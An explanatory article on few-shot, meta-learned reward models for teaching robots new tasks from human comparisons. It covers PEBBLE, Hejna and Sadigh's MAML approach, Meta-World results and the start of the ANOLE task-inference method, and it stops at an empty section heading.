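# Few-shot adaptation of meta-learned reward models to new robot tasks

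## Why learning a robot's reward from comparisons takes so many queries

Few-shot adaptation of reward models is a way to teach robots new tasks from a small number of human judgements. To learn a task such as opening a drawer by trial and error, a robot needs a measure of how well it is doing. One way to supply that measure is to show a person two short clips of the robot's behaviour, ask which is better, and fit a function to many such answers. This can take thousands of answers without prior knowledge. Few-shot methods use existing knowledge, most often data from earlier tasks, and aim to need only a few dozen to a few hundred answers.

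### Rewards, policies and segments

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error. At every time step, the robot is in some state (the positions of its gripper and the drawer) and takes an action (such as a small movement of the arm). The policy, in practice a neural network, picks an action for each state. A reward function gives each pair of state and action a number, and the training algorithm changes the policy so that the robot collects more reward over time.

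Engineers usually write the reward function by hand, which is harder than it looks. *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL* (Hejna and Sadigh, 2022) gives the example of opening a door. If the reward comes only once the door is open, the robot learns nothing until it opens the door by luck. A reward at every step has to combine the angle of the door, the distance to the handle and anything else that matters into one number, and the robot may then learn to earn a high reward in a way nobody intended. In *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021), for example, a simulated walker trained on its benchmark's own reward reached the maximum score while walking on one leg. It used both legs when trained on 200 human comparisons instead of the hand-written reward.

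*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) introduced the comparison method in its current form. Each query asks a person which of two segments is better. A segment is a short stretch of behaviour, one or two seconds of video in their experiments. The person may also call the two equal or decline to compare them. Christiano and colleagues used the answers to train a reward model, a neural network that takes the place of a hand-written reward function, and trained the policy on its output.

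### From answers to a reward function

A comparison contains no numbers, so something has to connect "the first one is better" to a reward at each time step. Nearly all of this literature uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. Add up the predicted rewards over the steps of each segment and call the totals R₁ and R₂. The model then gives the probability that a person prefers the first segment:

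P(first preferred) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

With totals of 3 and 2, this comes to 73%. Equal totals give 50%, and totals of 3 and 0 give 95%. The result depends only on the difference between the totals, just as the difference between two chess players' Elo ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

Training adjusts the reward model to make the answers people gave as probable as possible. The usual measure of error is the cross-entropy loss, which for a single answer is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave that answer. If the model's rewards total 3 for the first segment and 2 for the second, the loss is 0.31 when the person prefers the first. When the person prefers the second, the loss is 1.31, and training raises the rewards in the second segment and lowers those in the first.

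In this formula, adding 5 to the reward at every step raises both totals equally if the segments are the same length, so the person's answers can't be used to detect the shift. Christiano and colleagues rescale the predicted rewards to an average of zero. Doubling every reward does change the prediction, from 73% for totals of 3 and 2 to 88% for totals of 6 and 4, so the size of the rewards reflects how consistently the person chooses.

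In most experiments, a program stands in for the person. It uses the task's known reward function to compute each clip's total reward and picks the clip with the higher total. These synthetic labels are easy to produce and always correct, which makes them convenient for measuring progress but a poor imitation of people. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) introduced a benchmark with simulated teachers that behave more like people. They may err at random in one query out of ten, weigh the end of a clip more than its beginning, skip pairs in which neither clip shows anything useful, or answer with Bradley-Terry noise. PEBBLE and an updated version of the 2017 algorithm both did well with correct labels but often did poorly once some labels could be wrong.

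### The PEBBLE loop

PEBBLE is the algorithm that most few-shot methods extend or compare against. It runs as follows.

1. **Explore.** Before the first query the robot moves about without a task and earns a bonus for reaching states far from those it has already visited. Clips from an untrained policy show little but random motion, and a person can hardly rank them.
2. **Choose queries.** At regular intervals the program draws a large batch of segment pairs from stored experience and keeps those whose answer is most uncertain under the current reward model.
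3. **Fit the reward.** The new answers join all the old ones, and the program trains the reward model on the whole set with the cross-entropy loss.
4. **Relabel.** The program recomputes the reward of every stored step with the new reward model.
5. **Update the policy.** A standard algorithm called Soft Actor-Critic trains the policy on the relabelled experience while the robot gathers more, until the next round of queries.

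Relabelling makes it possible to reuse old data. Soft Actor-Critic learns from all of the robot's past experience, and without relabelling, much of that experience would have outdated rewards, computed before later answers changed the reward model. Christiano and colleagues avoided this problem by using algorithms that learn only from fresh experience, but those algorithms need far more of it.

Methods that choose queries by uncertainty can measure it in two ways. PEBBLE trains an ensemble of three reward models and by default picks the pairs whose predicted preference probability is closest to 50%. It can instead pick the pairs on which the three models disagree most. If all three gave a pair exactly 50%, the default rule would select it and the disagreement rule would not. If they gave it 10%, 50% and 90%, both rules would. Hejna and Sadigh choose queries by disagreement.

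Neither rule has removed the need for many queries. Christiano and colleagues call their disagreement rule a crude approximation to the value of a query, and on some of their tasks it made results worse than choosing at random. In PEBBLE, both rules beat random choice on a four-legged walking task and on the harder arm tasks, but made little difference on the easier ones. Even a well-chosen query provides only a limited amount of information.

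### Why one answer settles so little

Suppose a segment shows a gripper reaching a drawer handle, closing on it, and pulling the drawer open, and a person prefers this segment to another whose total predicted reward is 2. Reward models that assign the three moments (3, 0, 0), (1, 1, 1) or (0, 0, 3) all give the segment a total of 3. Each model therefore predicts the person's answer with 73% probability and has a loss of 0.31, so the answer provides no basis for choosing between them. The policies they produce would still differ a good deal. Under (3, 0, 0), the robot would maximize its reward by hovering at the handle forever, while under (0, 0, 3) it would be rewarded only for the open drawer.

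In this example, the cross-entropy loss pushes up the reward of all three moments equally, with a gradient of magnitude 0.27 per step, regardless of which one the person had in mind. Verma and Metcalf (2024), in *Hindsight PRIORs for Reward Learning from Human Preferences*, treat this as a credit assignment problem: the person judges the whole segment, and the reward model has to divide that judgment among the segment's steps. They argue that when there are few answers, the choice among the reward functions that fit them becomes arbitrary. The model can get the total reward right for every segment it has seen, distribute it wrongly among the steps, and then fail on behaviour it has not seen.

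In principle, more answers remove this ambiguity. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out how much ambiguity would remain after infinitely many comparisons. If people answer exactly as the Bradley-Terry model assumes, and the queries may pair any two fragments of behaviour whatever their length, the answers determine the reward of every transition that can occur in the environment. This is possible because the answers are noisy. If a person picks the first segment in 73% of many repetitions, we can infer that its total reward is higher by 1, whereas a perfectly consistent teacher's answers show only which total is larger. Even infinitely many error-free synthetic labels would therefore leave more ambiguity than noisy ones, since doubling every reward, for instance, would change none of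 them. At realistic budgets, however, error-free labels work better, as the B-Pref results show, because nobody repeats a query often enough to average the noise out.

The theorem also requires queries that no robot experiment uses, such as comparing a single transition with an empty clip. If the segments are of equal length, comparisons cannot determine the constant shift described above, no matter how many are collected. This is harmless when every episode lasts equally long, because the shift doesn't change which policy is best. The difficulty with comparisons therefore comes mostly from having finite data, and Skalse and colleagues leave to future work how much can be learned from a data set of a given size.

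A rough count suggests why learning a reward from a finite number of comparisons is hard. A choice between two segments carries at most one bit, so ten answers can at best single out one reward function from 1,024 equally plausible candidates. PEBBLE's reward networks have three layers of 256 units, with about 130,000 adjustable weights between those layers alone. Most settings of these weights don't describe a sensible task, but a freshly initialised network has no information to rule them out.

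Manipulation adds another difficulty because many arm tasks are sequential, as Hejna and Sadigh point out. A person can say where a block should go only once the robot has learned to grasp it. Early answers therefore concern behaviour that the robot will soon stop showing, and each new stage needs new answers.

### What the budgets look like

The standard benchmark for this is Meta-World, a simulated set of 50 manipulation tasks for one robot arm, such as opening drawers, closing windows and pushing blocks. *Meta-World* (2019), the paper that introduced it, presents tasks chosen to be varied but share structure. Earlier work on learning many tasks at once had often used Atari games, which differ so much in appearance, controls and objectives that training on several together frequently made results worse. All Meta-World tasks use the same format for states and actions, and the benchmark includes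 splits for testing transfer, with 10 or 45 tasks to learn from and 5 unseen ones to test on.

| Source | Tasks | Queries | Who answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | Simulated robotics, mostly locomotion | 700 | Paid contractors |
| PEBBLE | Walking and running | 400 to 1,400 | Synthetic labels |
| PEBBLE | Four Meta-World tasks, such as Door Open | 2,500 to 10,000 | Synthetic labels |
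| PEBBLE | Sweep Into and Drawer Open (Meta-World) | 25,000 to 50,000 | Synthetic labels |
| PEBBLE | New behaviours, such as a backflip | 50 to 200 | The authors |

The contractors took three to five seconds on average to answer a query. At that pace, a single task would take 21 to 35 hours of uninterrupted answering if it needed 25,000 queries, and 42 to 69 hours if it needed 50,000.

The experimenters chose these query budgets, and the minimum needed may be much lower. When Hejna and Sadigh cut the largest budgets to a twentieth, PEBBLE no longer learned a useful policy, so the true requirement presumably lies in between. They also found that longer segments (25 steps instead of 10) and more frequent feedback improved PEBBLE, so its original settings account for some of the queries it needed. The last row of the table shows that people have taught simulated robots quite striking behaviours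 in under an hour. However, none of those runs used Meta-World, and the evidence for them is video of the behaviour. The arm tasks, by contrast, have a strict test of success and, in PEBBLE's version, starting positions and goals that vary between attempts.

Results from different papers are also hard to compare. McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues (2025) found in *Meta-World+* that the Meta-World benchmark's built-in reward functions had changed without documentation. When they re-ran one multi-task algorithm on ten tasks, it succeeded 26% of the time under the old rewards and 74% under the new ones. Synthetic labels come from these functions, so a change of version can alter both the labels a reward model learns from and the final score.

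The basic method has changed little since then. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) still fits its pairwise baselines on Meta-World with the Bradley-Terry loss, using labels from a vision-language model. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) uses 2,000 comparisons for each of its three Meta-World training tasks. That is far below PEBBLE's largest query budgets, but still far more comparisons than most people would be willing to make to teach a robot one skill.

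### The few-shot problem

Hejna and Sadigh formalize the alternative using a distribution of tasks, p(T). Each task τᵢ drawn from it consists of a reward function rᵢ and a transition function Pᵢ, which determines how actions change the state. All tasks share the same states, actions and discount factor, which sets how much less a later reward counts than an immediate one. The reward functions are unknown and differ from task to task. The transition functions sometimes differ too, since a drawer moves differently from a door. The robot has data from N pretraining tasks, τ₁, …, τ_N, and the aim is to learn a good policy for a new target task from as few human queries as possible.

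The data from the earlier tasks can take any form that is enough to estimate those tasks' rewards, such as recorded rewards, old comparisons, or policies that already work. Only queries on the target task are counted. This is reasonable if the earlier data already exist or come from a simulator, but it understates the work involved if somebody has to produce them for the purpose.

The earlier data provide a prior, which makes some reward functions more plausible than others before the person answers any queries about the target task. The plausibility of a reward function after the answers is proportional to its plausibility before them, multiplied by the probability that it gives to each answer. In the drawer example, experience with windows and doors might make (0, 0, 3) nine times as plausible as (3, 0, 0). The person's first answer fits both equally well, so the odds stay at nine to one.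 If the prior is wrong, correcting it takes a query that distinguishes the two candidates. One such query compares a clip of the gripper reaching the handle with a clip of the drawer coming open, where nothing else in either clip affects the reward. The clips' totals are 3 and 0 under (3, 0, 0), and 0 and 3 under (0, 0, 3). One answer in favour of the handle clip shifts the odds by a factor of 20, to about two to one for (3, 0, 0). A good prior therefore reduces the number of queries needed by settling what the answers leave open, while a bad one takes extra queries to correct.

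With a neural network, nobody writes the prior down as explicit probabilities, so it has to be supplied in another way. It can be in the reward model's starting weights, which MAML (Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning) chooses so that a few training steps fit the model to a new task. It can also be a task embedding, a short vector that represents a task and that the person's answers help identify. Cross-task preference alignment transfers labels from an earlier task to the new one, and other methods start from an existing reward function or from one large reward model pretrained on many tasks. Verma and Metcalf's method needs no earlier tasks. It gets its prior from the target task itself by estimating how much each moment of a segment is likely to have influenced the person's answer.

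## Meta-learning the reward model's starting weights

PEBBLE starts training its reward model from random weights. Hejna and Sadigh instead use MAML to learn better starting weights from earlier tasks. On five of six unseen manipulation tasks in simulation, their method matched a policy trained on the true reward, using a twentieth of PEBBLE's largest original query budgets.

### Earlier work with success examples and demonstrations

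Researchers at Berkeley had already used MAML to learn rewards from other kinds of human input. Xie, Singh and colleagues (2018), in *Few-Shot Goal Inference for Visuomotor Learning and Planning*, gave a robot five images of a finished task, such as a fork lying to the right of a plate. A neural network learned to recognise success from these images, and its output served as the reward. Five successes and no failures are normally useless for training a classifier, because a network that labels every image a success fits them perfectly. Xie and colleagues therefore used failures from earlier tasks. For each of those tasks, they adapted the network on successes alone, then scored it on both successes and failures. This training favoured starting weights that, when adapted to successes alone, produced a network that also rejected failures.

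In a simulated navigation task, the robot reached the right object in 77.8% of trials, compared with 33% and 44% for two rewards that measured similarity to the example images. In most failures on a rope-shaping task, the policy had learned to get a high score from the classifier without forming the shape. The classifier stayed fixed after adapting to the five images, so nobody could correct such errors. Asking a person for comparisons throughout training, as PEBBLE does, makes these corrections possible.

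*Learning a Prior over Intent via Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Ratner and colleagues, 2018) uses inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from demonstrations of good behaviour rather than from comparisons. It models the probability of a demonstrated trajectory as proportional to exp(R), where R is the trajectory's total reward. The Bradley-Terry model has the same form, but it compares a segment with one alternative, whereas this model compares a trajectory with everything the robot could have done. Training therefore takes a lot of computation, because each step has to solve for the best policy under the current reward, and MAML then has to differentiate through the solution. With comparisons, a training step needs only the total rewards of two segments.

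Xu and colleagues tested their method in simulated houses, where an agent had to go to an object or fetch it. They used 1,004 pretraining tasks and five demonstrations of each new task. The table shows how often the agent succeeded.

| Starting weights of the reward model | New tasks in familiar houses | New tasks in unseen houses |
|---|---|---|
| MAML | 77.3% | 82.6% |
| Random | 65.4% | 76.5% |
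| Ordinary pretraining on all tasks at once | 60.8% | 73.3% |
| MAML, before seeing the demonstrations | 20.7% | 25.3% |

Ordinary pretraining on the earlier data caused negative transfer, while MAML improved results using the same data. The last row shows that the MAML weights were a poor reward function until they were adapted. MAML's advantage also shrank with more data. In a second, simpler navigation environment, training from random weights caught up once there were 20 or more demonstrations.

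Xu and colleagues also explain how the starting weights act as a prior. A few gradient steps can't move the weights far, so adaptation favours reward functions close to the initial one. For a linear model with a quadratic loss, taking a few steps is equivalent to putting a Gaussian prior on the weights, centred on their starting values. The prior's width depends on the step size, the number of steps and the curvature of the loss. They call the equivalence a coarse approximation for deep networks.

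### The MAML update for comparisons

Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, introduced MAML for any model that learns by gradient descent. Hejna and Sadigh apply it to the cross-entropy loss on comparisons. Write ψ for the weights of the reward model, Dᵢ for the comparisons from pretraining task i, and L(ψ, Dᵢ) for the average loss on them. The inner step adapts the weights to one task:

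ψᵢ′ = ψ − α ∇L(ψ, Dᵢ)

Here α is the inner step size. The outer step then changes the starting weights so that the adapted weights do better, summed over tasks:

ψ ← ψ − β ∇ Σᵢ L(ψᵢ′, Dᵢ)

The outer loss depends on the adapted weights ψᵢ′, but the gradient in the outer step is taken with respect to the starting weights ψ. By the chain rule, the contribution of task i is

(I − αHᵢ) ∇L(ψᵢ′, Dᵢ)

where I is the identity matrix and Hᵢ is the matrix of second derivatives of the inner loss at ψ. The right-hand factor says which way the adapted weights should have moved. The left-hand factor translates this into a change to the starting weights, and it accounts for much of MAML's computing cost. Finn and colleagues tried leaving out Hᵢ. On an image recognition test with five examples per category, accuracy was 63.15% without it and 63.11% with it, and the computation ran about a third faster.

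The outer step should use comparisons that the inner step has not seen, because otherwise the search could favour weights that let the model memorise answers quickly. Hejna and Sadigh write Dᵢ in both steps, but their settings specify 32 comparisons for the inner step and 32 for the outer step, with four tasks in each update.

They also let MAML learn the inner step sizes, following Antoniou, Edwards and Storkey (2018), in *How to train your MAML*. A fixed step size needs an expensive search, and a poor choice can do a lot of damage. *Meta-Dataset* (2019), a benchmark for few-shot image recognition, reports a large gain for the simplified form of MAML from an inner step size about ten times larger than its previous best. Learning the step size requires one more derivative of the outer loss:

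∂L(ψᵢ′)/∂α = −∇L(ψ) · ∇L(ψᵢ′)

The first gradient on the right comes from the inner comparisons and the second from the held-out ones. When they point in similar directions, their product is positive and training increases α, since a longer step would have helped on the held-out comparisons too; when they conflict, training decreases α. MAML can still be hard to train. In an image recognition experiment by Antoniou and colleagues, two of three runs of the original algorithm became unstable.

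### A worked example with one weight

Suppose the reward model has a single weight ψ, and the reward is ψ times the distance a drawer moves outward. In the first segment the drawer moves out by one unit, and in the second it stays still, so the segments' total rewards are ψ and 0. The two pretraining tasks are opening the drawer and closing it. The person prefers the first segment in the opening task and the second in the closing task.

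At ψ = 0 the model assigns each segment a probability of 0.50. One answer from the opening task produces a gradient of magnitude 0.5, so an inner step of size 1 moves ψ to 0.5 and raises the first segment's probability to 0.62. An answer from the closing task moves ψ to −0.5 and raises the second segment's probability to 0.62. In both tasks the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.47. The two tasks contribute −0.28 and +0.28 to the outer gradient, which cancel, so MAML leaves the starting weight at 0.

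Starting at ψ = 2 would suit the opening task, where the probability of the correct answer is 0.88 before adaptation and 0.89 after it. But in the closing task, one answer would only lower ψ to 1.12, and the model would give the correct answer a probability of 0.25. The average loss after adaptation would be 0.76. The outer step would therefore move ψ back toward 0, where one answer is enough to make the model favor opening or closing.

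Ordinary pretraining on both tasks would also end at 0 in this example, because that is the best compromise between opposite preferences. The two methods differ once the model has a second weight, v, and the reward is w × v times the distance the drawer moves. As long as w is 0, the model predicts 0.50 whatever v is, so ordinary pretraining does not favour any value of v. But v determines how much the first answer can change the prediction. With v = 0, a gradient step changes neither weight and the prediction stays at 0.50. With v = 2, a step of size 1 moves w to 1, the product becomes 2, and the probability of the correct answer rises to 0.88. MAML measures the loss after the step, so it favours the larger v. The model then learns from the pretraining tasks that the drawer's movement matters, and it needs the person's answer only for the direction of the preference.

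Finn and colleagues found the same difference in an experiment with sine curves of varying height and phase. A network pretrained on all the curves at once had received contradictory targets for the same inputs and could not adapt to a new curve from five points. The MAML network adapted from five points and also filled in parts of the curve where it had no points.

In the one-weight example, the learned step size depends on how often answers are wrong. From ψ = 0, a step of size 4 would raise the probability to 0.88 instead of 0.62, and an even larger step would do better because the answers are never wrong. If each answer were wrong 10% of the time, two answers to the same query would agree 82% of the time, and MAML would learn a step size of about 3, which gives a prediction of 0.82. Synthetic labels contain no such errors, so step sizes learned from them may be too large for answers from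 people, who do make mistakes.

### How Hejna and Sadigh made the pretraining data

The pretraining data come from ten Meta-World tasks, each with 25 variations that differ in where objects start and where they should end up, for a total of 250 reward functions. The observation doesn't include the goal position, so the robot has to infer it from the reward, and the same state and action can earn different rewards in two variations. A single reward function can't fit all the variations, which is a good reason to expect MAML to help.

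For every variation, Hejna and Sadigh recorded 52 episodes of behaviour, using the scripted policies that come with Meta-World:

- 15 episodes from the expert policy for that variation
- 25 from policies for other variations of the same task
- 10 from expert policies for entirely different tasks
- 2 of random actions

They added a little random noise to the actions. They then drew 6,000 random pairs of segments from each variation's episodes and labelled them with the true reward function, producing 1.5 million synthetic labels in total.

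The mixture lets the reward model learn from several kinds of contrast. Comparing an expert segment with a random one shows roughly what progress looks like. A segment aimed at the wrong goal position is harder to rank, because the arm handles the right object competently and only the destination is wrong. This resembles the stage of a new task when a half-trained policy already reaches the object and the person has to say what should happen to it. Hejna and Sadigh say they did not tune the data for their experiments on a Franka robot arm, unlike in Meta-World, so the proportions above may partly reflect trial and error.

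If the earlier tasks' rewards are unknown but their policies are available, Hejna and Sadigh suggest replacing these labels by treating behaviour from task i's policy as better for task i than behaviour from any other policy. They did not test this, as all their experiments use labels from the true reward.

### Adapting to the new task

Hejna and Sadigh pretrain an ensemble of three reward models. On the target task, their method then alternates between issuing queries and training the policy.

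1. **Ask.** Every 5,000 steps in the environment, the program asks 8 to 20 queries, depending on the task. It picks the first session's pairs at random. Later it picks the pairs on which the three reward models disagree most.
2. **Reset.** The program puts the reward models back to their pretrained weights.
3. **Adapt.** From there it takes gradient steps on all the answers collected so far, old and new. It stops when a model predicts 95% of them correctly, or after 40 steps.
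4. **Fall back.** If 40 steps were not enough, it trains the model further with Adam, the standard optimiser that PEBBLE uses for its reward models.
5. **Update the policy.** Soft Actor-Critic continues training on stored experience. The program computes the rewards with the new model each time it draws a batch, which has the same effect as PEBBLE's relabelling.

Resetting discards the current reward model but loses no answers, because the program keeps them all and trains on them again. Hejna and Sadigh reset the model because the reward function that best fits the answers shifts as the robot's behaviour changes. MAML prepared one particular set of weights for quick adaptation, and a model that has already adapted to the early answers no longer has those weights. Without the reset, each session would start from weights trained on comparisons of behaviour the robot no longer produces.

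Resetting to the pretrained weights is also consistent with treating them as a prior. Bayes' rule counts the prior once and each answer once, and fitting all the answers together from the pretrained weights approximates this. Continuing from the last session's weights would make the result depend on the order in which the answers arrived.

The fallback to Adam training weakens the influence of the prior. With only eight answers, 95% accuracy means getting all eight right, which 40 steps can often achieve without changing the weights much. Several hundred answers may require a larger change, and Adam training doesn't limit that change as the 40 steps do. This is sensible if the pretrained weights are a poor start, since the model can still learn the task from its answers. But results at the larger budgets may come less from MAML's quick adaptation and more from the pretrained weights being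 a reasonable starting point for ordinary training.

Even with an adapted reward model, the robot must learn its policy from scratch, which takes a great deal of practice on each new task. Hejna and Sadigh accept this because fitting a reward model to labelled comparisons is supervised learning, which is much easier than adapting a policy by reinforcement learning. They expect policy adaptation to need more queries.

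### Results on six unseen tasks

The six target tasks include Sweep Into, Drawer Open and Button Press, which Hejna and Sadigh chose because they were among the hardest in PEBBLE's experiments. The researchers changed the benchmark's standard set of ten training tasks to keep these tasks out of pretraining. They ran each method five times per task, and a program answered the queries with synthetic labels.

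| Target task | Total queries | Queries per session | Budget for the full-size PEBBLE runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Window Close | 200 | 8 | 4,000 |
| Door Close | 200 | 8 | 4,000 |
| Door Unlock | 500 | 8 | 10,000 |
| Button Press | 500 | 8 | 10,000 |
| Drawer Open | 1,000 | 10 | 20,000 |
| Sweep Into | 2,500 | 20 | 50,000 |

Hejna and Sadigh's few-shot method reached a success rate near 100% on almost all of the tasks. On every task except Button Press, it ended up performing as well as Soft Actor-Critic trained on the true reward. Hejna and Sadigh do not explain the exception. PEBBLE failed with the same small query budgets, and did no better than the few-shot method even with 20 times as many queries.

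The 20-fold figure compares chosen budgets, not the minimum each method needs. If PEBBLE could succeed with five times the few-shot budget, for instance, the reduction would be only fivefold. But the few-shot budgets weren't minimal either. Halving the queries to 100 for Window Close, 250 for Door Unlock and 1,250 for Sweep Into barely changed performance. Hejna and Sadigh acknowledge that the harder tasks still needed more answers than most people would want to give.

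Choosing queries by disagreement helped on some tasks, most of all on Drawer Open, and made no difference on others. Lee and colleagues found something similar for PEBBLE. The large saving therefore seems to come mainly from the pretraining, which both query rules shared, although the benefit on Drawer Open shows that the choice of queries can still matter even with a good prior.

Hejna and Sadigh also report gains over PEBBLE with human answers and on a real Franka arm. They suspect that pretraining hindered the reward model in one of the human tests, Door Close.

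### How fair the comparisons are

Hejna and Sadigh ran every method without PEBBLE's opening exploration phase. They say it brought no large improvement on manipulation tasks, where the arm has to reach particular objects and use them in particular ways. Lee and colleagues measured the contribution of exploration on a four-legged walking task, so their results don't test this claim. Hejna and Sadigh otherwise strengthened PEBBLE by changing the segment length to 25 steps and giving feedback more often. The gap on Meta-World is probably too wide for the missing exploration phase to explain fully, but running complete PEBBLE at the small budgets would have settled the question.

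The omission matters more in their locomotion experiment, Cheetah Velocity, which they adapted from Finn and colleagues. A simulated two-legged runner has to move at 1.5 metres per second. The ten pretraining tasks use other target speeds between 0.25 and 2.75 metres per second, with 40,000 synthetic labels each. Hejna and Sadigh's method converged after about 100 queries, however they spread the queries over training, while PEBBLE did not come close with 1,000. But Hejna and Sadigh say that exploration helps on locomotion tasks, so PEBBLE lacked a component that was likely to be useful here. It is hard to say how useful, because when Lee and colleagues added the exploration phase to an older comparison method, it improved results on two of their three locomotion tasks, but not on the cheetah task.

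Cheetah Velocity also suits a learned prior unusually well, because the tasks differ only in speed and the new speed lies between two that the reward model has already seen, 1.25 and 1.75 metres per second. In principle, four well-chosen yes-or-no answers could pick out one speed from the eleven, which is far fewer than 100 queries. However, the model doesn't receive a list of possible speeds and must infer from the answers that speed is what varies.

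The third baseline, Init, starts from the pretrained weights and then trains the reward model as PEBBLE does, with Adam and without resetting. On Meta-World it generally did better than PEBBLE but worse than the full method. On Cheetah Velocity it did about as well as the full method, though its final performance was slightly worse in two of the three feedback schedules. Pretraining therefore helps even without MAML's way of adapting, and it provides most of the benefit on an easy family of tasks.

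Hejna and Sadigh take the remaining gap on Meta-World as evidence that re-adapting after every session is important. But Init lacks both the full method's reset and its gradient steps with learned sizes, so the experiment can't show which of them matters. A version with the reset followed by Adam training would separate their effects.

A change of loss function can't explain Init's weakness either, because Init uses the same loss throughout. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) describes a case in which fine-tuning a pretrained reward model failed almost completely after such a change. Pretraining had minimised the squared error on demonstrations, while fine-tuning used the cross-entropy loss on comparisons. At the switch, the gradients collapsed to nearly zero and the reward model stopped changing. This result does count against Hejna and Sadigh's suggestion that pretraining directly on reward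 values, which also switches losses, might further improve their method.

None of the baselines uses ordinary pretraining. Init's weights also come from MAML, so comparing it with PEBBLE shows the value of earlier data, and comparing it with the full method shows the value of the adaptation procedure. Neither comparison shows whether MAML finds better starting weights than training one reward model on all 1.5 million labels. The best evidence in reward learning that it does is the experiment by Xu and colleagues, where ordinary pretraining did worse than random weights, but that experiment used demonstrations and navigation tasks. Finn and colleagues also found that MAML beat ordinary pretraining when adapting the policies of simulated runners, and that pretraining was sometimes worse than a random start.

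Hejna and Sadigh also tested comparisons against success examples, the kind of input that Xie and colleagues used. For the success examples, they used Recursive Classification of Examples (RCE), which trains a policy from examples of successful states. Each method got 200 pieces of input. On the cheetah task, RCE learned more slowly and ended with lower performance, even when its examples came from an expert policy. It failed when the examples were random states relabelled with the target speed, because such states don't show how the legs should move. It also failed in a maze-like task where the agent had to get around a barrier, which the few-shot method solved almost as well as Soft Actor-Critic with the true reward. These results support using comparisons for tasks where the manner of moving matters or the goal is far away. However, the experiment didn't test Xie and colleagues' method,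 which learns from earlier tasks, while RCE had none to learn from.

### Replications and later use

Other researchers have adopted parts of the approach since 2022. *Inverse Preference Learning* (2023) builds its Meta-World data from a similar mixture, with equal numbers of episodes from the expert policy, other variations of the task, unrelated tasks and random actions. It uses this stored data to learn a single task, without meta-learning. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* collects its Meta-World data in much the same way.

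Researchers have also used this kind of meta-learning to train language models. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) treats each user as a task and learns starting weights for a reward model that can adapt to a new user from a few examples of their preferences. *Meta-Learning Preferences for Multilingual LLM Alignment* (2026) does the same for languages. Both use the inner and outer steps described above. They adapt the model to a fixed set of preferences, so they offer no evidence about the reset, which Hejna and Sadigh introduced because a robot's data change while it learns.

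Later robotics results are hard to compare with the 20-fold figure. *Preference VLM* (2025) combines human answers with labels from a pretrained vision-language model, and reports matching or exceeding PEBBLE on five Meta-World tasks with half as many human labels. The two ratios are measured against different label budgets, so a method that halves a small budget may need fewer human labels than one that divides a large budget by 20. Ranking the methods would require testing them on the same tasks, with the same benchmark version and the same budgets.

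The closest thing to a replication of Hejna and Sadigh's work is a University of Michigan student project, *Comparison of Various Meta-Learning Paradigms in Few-Shot Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Kapnadak, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024). The students generated data with Hejna and Sadigh's published code but couldn't get its MAML part to run because some of its dependencies were out of date, so they wrote their own version and pretrained it on ten Meta-World tasks. They also tried a variant of MAML with several inner steps and Reptile, a simpler algorithm that trains on a task with ordinary gradient steps and then moves the starting weights part of the way toward the trained weights. All three predicted preferences on new tasks about equally well.

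This agrees with the finding by Finn and colleagues that MAML loses little without its second derivatives. It suggests that the choice of meta-learning algorithm isn't critical, but it is weak evidence for anything more. Kapnadak and colleagues chose all queries at random and compared the three algorithms only with one another, so their results don't show how much any of them improves on random starting weights. They also never trained a policy on the learned rewards. A reward model can rank most recorded segments correctly and still mislead a policy trained to maximize its scores, as happened with the rope. The evidence for the 20-fold saving in queries therefore still comes from Hejna and Sadigh's own experiments.

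## Inferring which task it is from the answers, and adapting the policy

Hejna and Sadigh's robot has to learn its policy from scratch on every new task, however good its reward model is. It could skip this step if it already had a policy for each task in a family and only had to infer which task the person wants. Two methods, ANOLE and POEM, take this approach and identify the task from about ten comparisons. Most of their tests use variations of one simple task, such as changing a simulated runner's target speed.

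### A policy that takes the task as an input

In ANOLE, the task embedding is a vector z of five numbers. The policy network receives z together with the state, so a single network can produce many behaviours, such as running forward for one value of z and backward for another. Pretraining uses reinforcement learning on many tasks with known rewards to learn the embeddings and the policy together. Adapting to a new task then only requires finding a suitable z, while the network's weights stay fixed.

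The earlier algorithm PEARL (not the later label-transfer method of the same name) infers z from rewards. The robot attempts the task, and an inference network turns the recorded states, actions and rewards into a probability distribution over z. The robot then draws a new z from this distribution and tries again. Latent-context meta-inverse reinforcement learning also uses an inference network, but computes z from a demonstration. A reward model then takes z as an extra input and outputs the reward for the task.

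Comparisons give an inference network much less information. Ren, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Meta Reinforcement Learning for Preference-based Fast Adaptation*, note that such networks already perform poorly when rewards are sparse, and a comparison gives only one bit about two whole clips. Their method, ANOLE (Adaptation with Noisy OracLE), replaces the inference network with a search over a list of candidate embeddings.

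### Finding one speed among eight

Suppose the candidates are eight target speeds for a walking robot, from 1 to 8 km/h, and the person wants 6. Each query shows the robot walking at two steady speeds, and the person picks the one closer to 6. They first pick 5 over 4, which rules out 1 to 4. They then pick 6 over 7, which leaves 5 and 6. Finally, they pick 6 over 5. Three answers are enough because each one halves the list.

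Suppose the person mistakenly picks 4 on the first query. Plain elimination permanently removes 5 to 8. The next query offers 2 or 3, and the last offers 3 or 4. The person correctly picks the faster clip both times, and the search ends at 4 km/h. All three answers are consistent with 4 km/h, so they give no sign of the mistake.

Ren and colleagues recognised this as the Rényi-Ulam game from information theory, in which one player thinks of something and the other guesses it from yes-or-no answers, some of which may be wrong. The guesser can tolerate wrong answers by counting how many answers contradict each candidate, instead of removing a candidate at the first contradiction.

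This tolerance requires extra queries. If at most one of K answers is wrong, each candidate can produce 1 + K sequences of answers: the correct one, and one for each position the error could occupy. No two candidates may share a sequence, and only 2ᴷ sequences exist. Eight candidates therefore require 8 × (1 + K) ≤ 2ᴷ, which first holds at K = 6. Allowing for one error raises the number of queries from three to at least six.

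### How ANOLE works

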